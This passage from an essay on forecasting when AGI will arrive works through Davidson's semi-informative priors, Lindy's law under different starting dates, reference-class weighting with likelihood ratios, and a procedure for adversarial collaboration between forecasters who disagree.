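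The simplest method is to treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this method because it would also have given researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and 91 percent in their first ten.

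His own version starts from a much lower chance, 1/*N*, for the first year. After *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *t* years is

*t*/(*N* + *n* + *t* − 1)

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*. The last column of the table applies the formula to each.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
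|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4.2 to 12 percent |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 8.9 percent |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 7.7 percent |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6.4 percent |

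The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson considered them the least relevant. He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies, 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Because all 11 had succeeded, he lowered his estimate to allow for failures missing from the list. He settled on 1 in 300, which gives a 4.2 percent chance by 2036.

In this model, decades of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who gave AGI a chance well under 4 percent would need to have expected, before anyone tried to build it, that it would take many hundreds of years.

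Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so far more "trials" would take place before 2036, and his central estimate rose to 8 percent using research effort and 15 percent using computing power. He chose weights by intuition, giving each of the three counts 30 percent and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15, or about 8 percent. His full calculation, which also varied the starting date and updated the weights, gave about the same result. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

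A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson accepted that the trials are unrealistic, but argued that this makes little difference to the result. He also modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers have to complete in order. That made early success much less likely, but after a few decades the two models' yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of each other. This answers the objection to the trials fairly well, but the choice of 1 in 300 still rests on four loosely related classes.

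### What has changed since 2021

By the end of 2026, researchers will have gone 70 years without AGI, and ten years will remain before Davidson's date. His formula for calendar years now gives 10/(300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6 percent. The forecast has fallen during a period of very rapid progress because the method counts every year without AGI as a failure, including a year in which AI learned to finish 27-hour tasks.

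Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were nowhere near it. Today the omission probably makes them too low.

Davidson's central estimate was a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel put that chance at 80 percent. The panel also gave a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2039 if it arrives by 2100. Together, these estimates imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, the same probability Davidson gave for a date 61 years later. The panel's looser limit on cost is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

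Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists Davidson's 8 percent alongside surveys and forecasts based on computing power. One of these is Davidson's own 2023 model, which put the median date for transformative AI at 2043. Without averaging the forecasts, the plan concludes that a wide range of dates is plausible, including some before 2030, and recommends safety methods that developers could use at any time. This approach is reasonable for a company deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't show how likely each date is.

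### Lindy's law and its clocks

Lindy's law, the default rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, needs even less information. It gives something that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more.

The formula follows from assuming that we observe the thing at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A thing that has lasted *T* years will last at least *t* more only if that share is *T*/(*T* + *t*) or less. Alexander gives the example of a walker who knows nothing about geysers and passes one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have had to arrive just before the end of a very long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another one within the hour is quite likely.

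Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that Laplace's rule leads to the same pattern. Each year a thing survives is evidence that its yearly chance of ending was low all along, so the pattern can arise even if things don't grow sturdier with age.

Applied to AI's seven years of rapid progress, the law gave a 22 percent chance that the progress would end within two more years. But the law can also be applied to the absence of AGI, which has lasted 70 years, since 1956. It then gives a 10/80, or 12.5 percent, chance that AGI will arrive within the next ten years.

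Alexander challenges people who treat AI as a mystery to explain why they don't use Lindy's law. A sceptic can reply that they do use it, but apply it to the wait for AGI. Under Lindy's law, the trend has a 7/12, or 58 percent, chance of lasting another five years, while the 70-year wait has only a 5/75, or 7 percent, chance of ending in that time. These results are compatible because the trend can continue without reaching AGI, but they conflict if one assumes that five more years of the trend would be enough to reach it.

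Even people who agree to measure how long we have waited for AGI have to choose when the wait began. The table uses starting dates that Davidson considered, plus Alexander's date of 2019.

| Start of the wait | Reason for starting there | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 2.6 percent |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11 percent |
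| 1956 | AI became a field of research | 12.5 percent |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 28 percent |
| 2019 | Developers began scaling up language models | 59 percent |

Davidson's formula is much less sensitive to the starting date. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised his 2036 forecast only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. His method is mathematically the same as Lindy's law with 299 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones, so a few decades more or less hardly change the forecast. But this also means that the imaginary years largely determine it.

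The wait for AI can be measured in units other than years. A comment on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests counting the people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, so a typical one should expect AI soon. Counting research effort has a similar effect. Suppose the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every five years, and so quadruples in ten. The chance that AGI takes more than four times the research done so far is 25 percent, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 75 percent. The same law gave 12.5 percent when the wait was measured in years.

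Forecasts based on Lindy's law have a good record, but they are very imprecise. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning to calculate ranges that should contain a thing's lifespan 95 percent of the time. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their ranges. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95 percent range for the time remaining runs from about two months to 273 years.

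Ord also warns that the law assumes we know nothing except how old something is. Applied to people, it predicts that a ten-year-old will live for ten more years and an 80-year-old for 80. Over a whole lifetime, these predictions are too high as often as too low, but most are badly wrong, and a table of human lifespans gives better ones. We know much more about AI than its age, so the law is at most a starting point.

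### Mixing the classes

In an essay on model combination, Muehlhauser recommends using many outside views and weighting each by its relevance. The forecaster can then adjust the result for anything they know about the particular case. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might predict how much they will enjoy it by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own taste for Asian food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet, they should adjust the prediction, because none of those sources reflects the fruit's effect.

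Suppose researchers can sort technologies into a slow class and a fast class without knowing when each one arrived. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that 10 percent of the slow class and 80 percent of the fast class reached a given milestone within a certain number of years. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to belong to either class would average the two rates and give AI a 45 percent chance of reaching the milestone in that time.

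Features of AI can then change the weights. A feature's likelihood ratio is its frequency in the fast class divided by its frequency in the slow class. If 60 percent of fast technologies and 20 percent of slow ones allowed quick, cheap trials, the ratio is 3. AI allows them, so the odds that it belongs to the fast class rise from even to 3 to 1. The weights become 75 and 25 percent, and the forecast becomes 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10, or 62.5 percent.

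AI also has early sales and heavy investment. Suppose each has a ratio of 3 on its own. Multiplying all three ratios would make the odds 27 to 1, but the features tend to occur together. Companies with early sales find it easier to attract investors, whose money pays for more trials.

Early sales are therefore weaker evidence once we know that a technology allows quick trials. Suppose that, among technologies with quick trials, 90 percent of the fast ones and 75 percent of the slow ones also had early sales. The ratio for early sales is then only 1.2. Suppose also that, among technologies with both features, 99 percent of the fast ones and 90 percent of the slow ones had heavy investment. That ratio is 1.1. The last row of the table adds AI's poor reliability, which has a ratio of 1/3 regardless of the other features.

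| Evidence added | Odds for the fast class if features are independent | Forecast | Odds allowing for overlap | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 45 percent | 1 to 1 | 45 percent |
| Quick trials | 3 to 1 | 62.5 percent | 3 to 1 | 62.5 percent |
| Early sales | 9 to 1 | 73 percent | 3.6 to 1 | 65 percent |
| Heavy investment | 27 to 1 | 77.5 percent | 4 to 1 | 66 percent |
| Poor reliability | 9 to 1 | 73 percent | 1.3 to 1 | 50 percent |

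Someone who treated the features as independent would end with 73 percent instead of 50, because they would count largely the same advantage three times and the disadvantage once.

Real likelihood ratios would also be very uncertain, because there are few technologies to count. If six of ten fast technologies and two of ten slow ones have a feature, the ratio is 3. Changing whether one technology in each group counts as having the feature could lower the ratio to 1.7 or raise it to 7. Measuring how the features overlap would take many more cases.

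The calculation also assumes that AI belongs entirely to one class. With enough evidence, nearly all the weight will go to whichever class fits better, even if neither fits well. Muehlhauser prefers methods that allow a combination of models to be right. A simple way to do this for AI is to weight the classes separately for each milestone, since the demonstration might come late even if the product then spreads quickly.

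### What the weights hide

Most of the dispute comes from the starting weights. Suppose a sceptic gives the fast class a weight of 10 percent and an optimist gives it 90 percent. Their forecasts start at 17 and 73 percent. After both accept all the evidence in the table and allow for the overlap, their forecasts are 19 and 75 percent, still 56 points apart. The sceptic would need evidence with a combined ratio of 81 to reach the optimist's starting point.

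An outsider who averaged the two and reported about 47 percent would hide the fact that neither of them believes that number. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that an average can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered.

In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree too much. He suggests that it would be reasonable to combine the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose ranges overlap a great deal despite their different medians. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone planning a career or a law has good reason to prepare for such a wide range. But combining forecasts doesn't show which expert is right, and the result depends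 on the experts being a fair sample.

Weighting several reference classes is still better than choosing a single technology as the comparison. If the sceptic and the optimist write down their weights, other people can see whether they disagree about the starting weights, the likelihood ratios or the forecast within each class. The starting weights are purely a matter of judgement, but researchers could check the other two, which are claims about past technologies.

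### A procedure for two opponents

Two people who disagree about AI timelines could take the following steps:

1. Choose one milestone, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and agree on a date and on who will decide whether AI has reached it.
2. Fix the features, the past technologies and the meaning of "late" in advance.
3. Have other people score the technologies and AI, ideally without knowing which technologies came early.
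4. Write down their starting weights and say in advance how much each possible result would change them.
5. Find questions that events will settle within a year or two and on which their forecasts clearly differ. For each possible answer, state what chance they would then give to the milestone.

The opponents could do the last step without the others, and it may help the most. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, no model has yet met the standard for an employee on any task. The opponents could forecast whether a model will meet it on half the tasks by the end of 2027. Suppose the optimist thinks this has an 80 percent chance and the sceptic 20 percent. Both would give AGI by 2035 a 70 percent chance if it happens and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. The optimist's overall forecast for AGI by 2035 is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62 percent, and the sceptic's is 38 percent. They disagree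 only about the test, so their forecasts for AGI will match once the result is known.

Now suppose the sceptic would give AGI only a 15 percent chance if a model passed, and 5 percent if none did. The sceptic's overall forecast is then 7 percent, 55 points below the optimist's. If a model passes, the sceptic will be at 15 percent and the optimist at 70, still 55 points apart. They disagree about what a pass would imply about AGI, so they should discuss what else AGI would require instead of arguing about test scores.

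METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small survey that used the same idea. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if each of several hypothetical results occurred. The aim was to find out where the experts disagreed most about the evidence.

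The opponents need questions on which their forecasts differ substantially. The test scores in the AI Digest survey did not help, because people with short and long timelines predicted them about equally well. If the optimist gives an event an 80 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 20 percent, its occurrence favours the optimist by 4 to 1, but by less than 1.1 to 1 if the sceptic gives it 75 percent. Several questions about programming would overlap, just as AI's features do, so the opponents should include some about reliability or use in ordinary workplaces.

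Researchers call this kind of joint work between opponents adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Such work doesn't reliably lead opponents to agree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked this way whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

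Doing best on the short-term questions wouldn't prove that someone is right about AGI either. It isn't yet clear whether people who forecast well over a year or two also do so over five to eight years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's questions about 2030 should help answer that.
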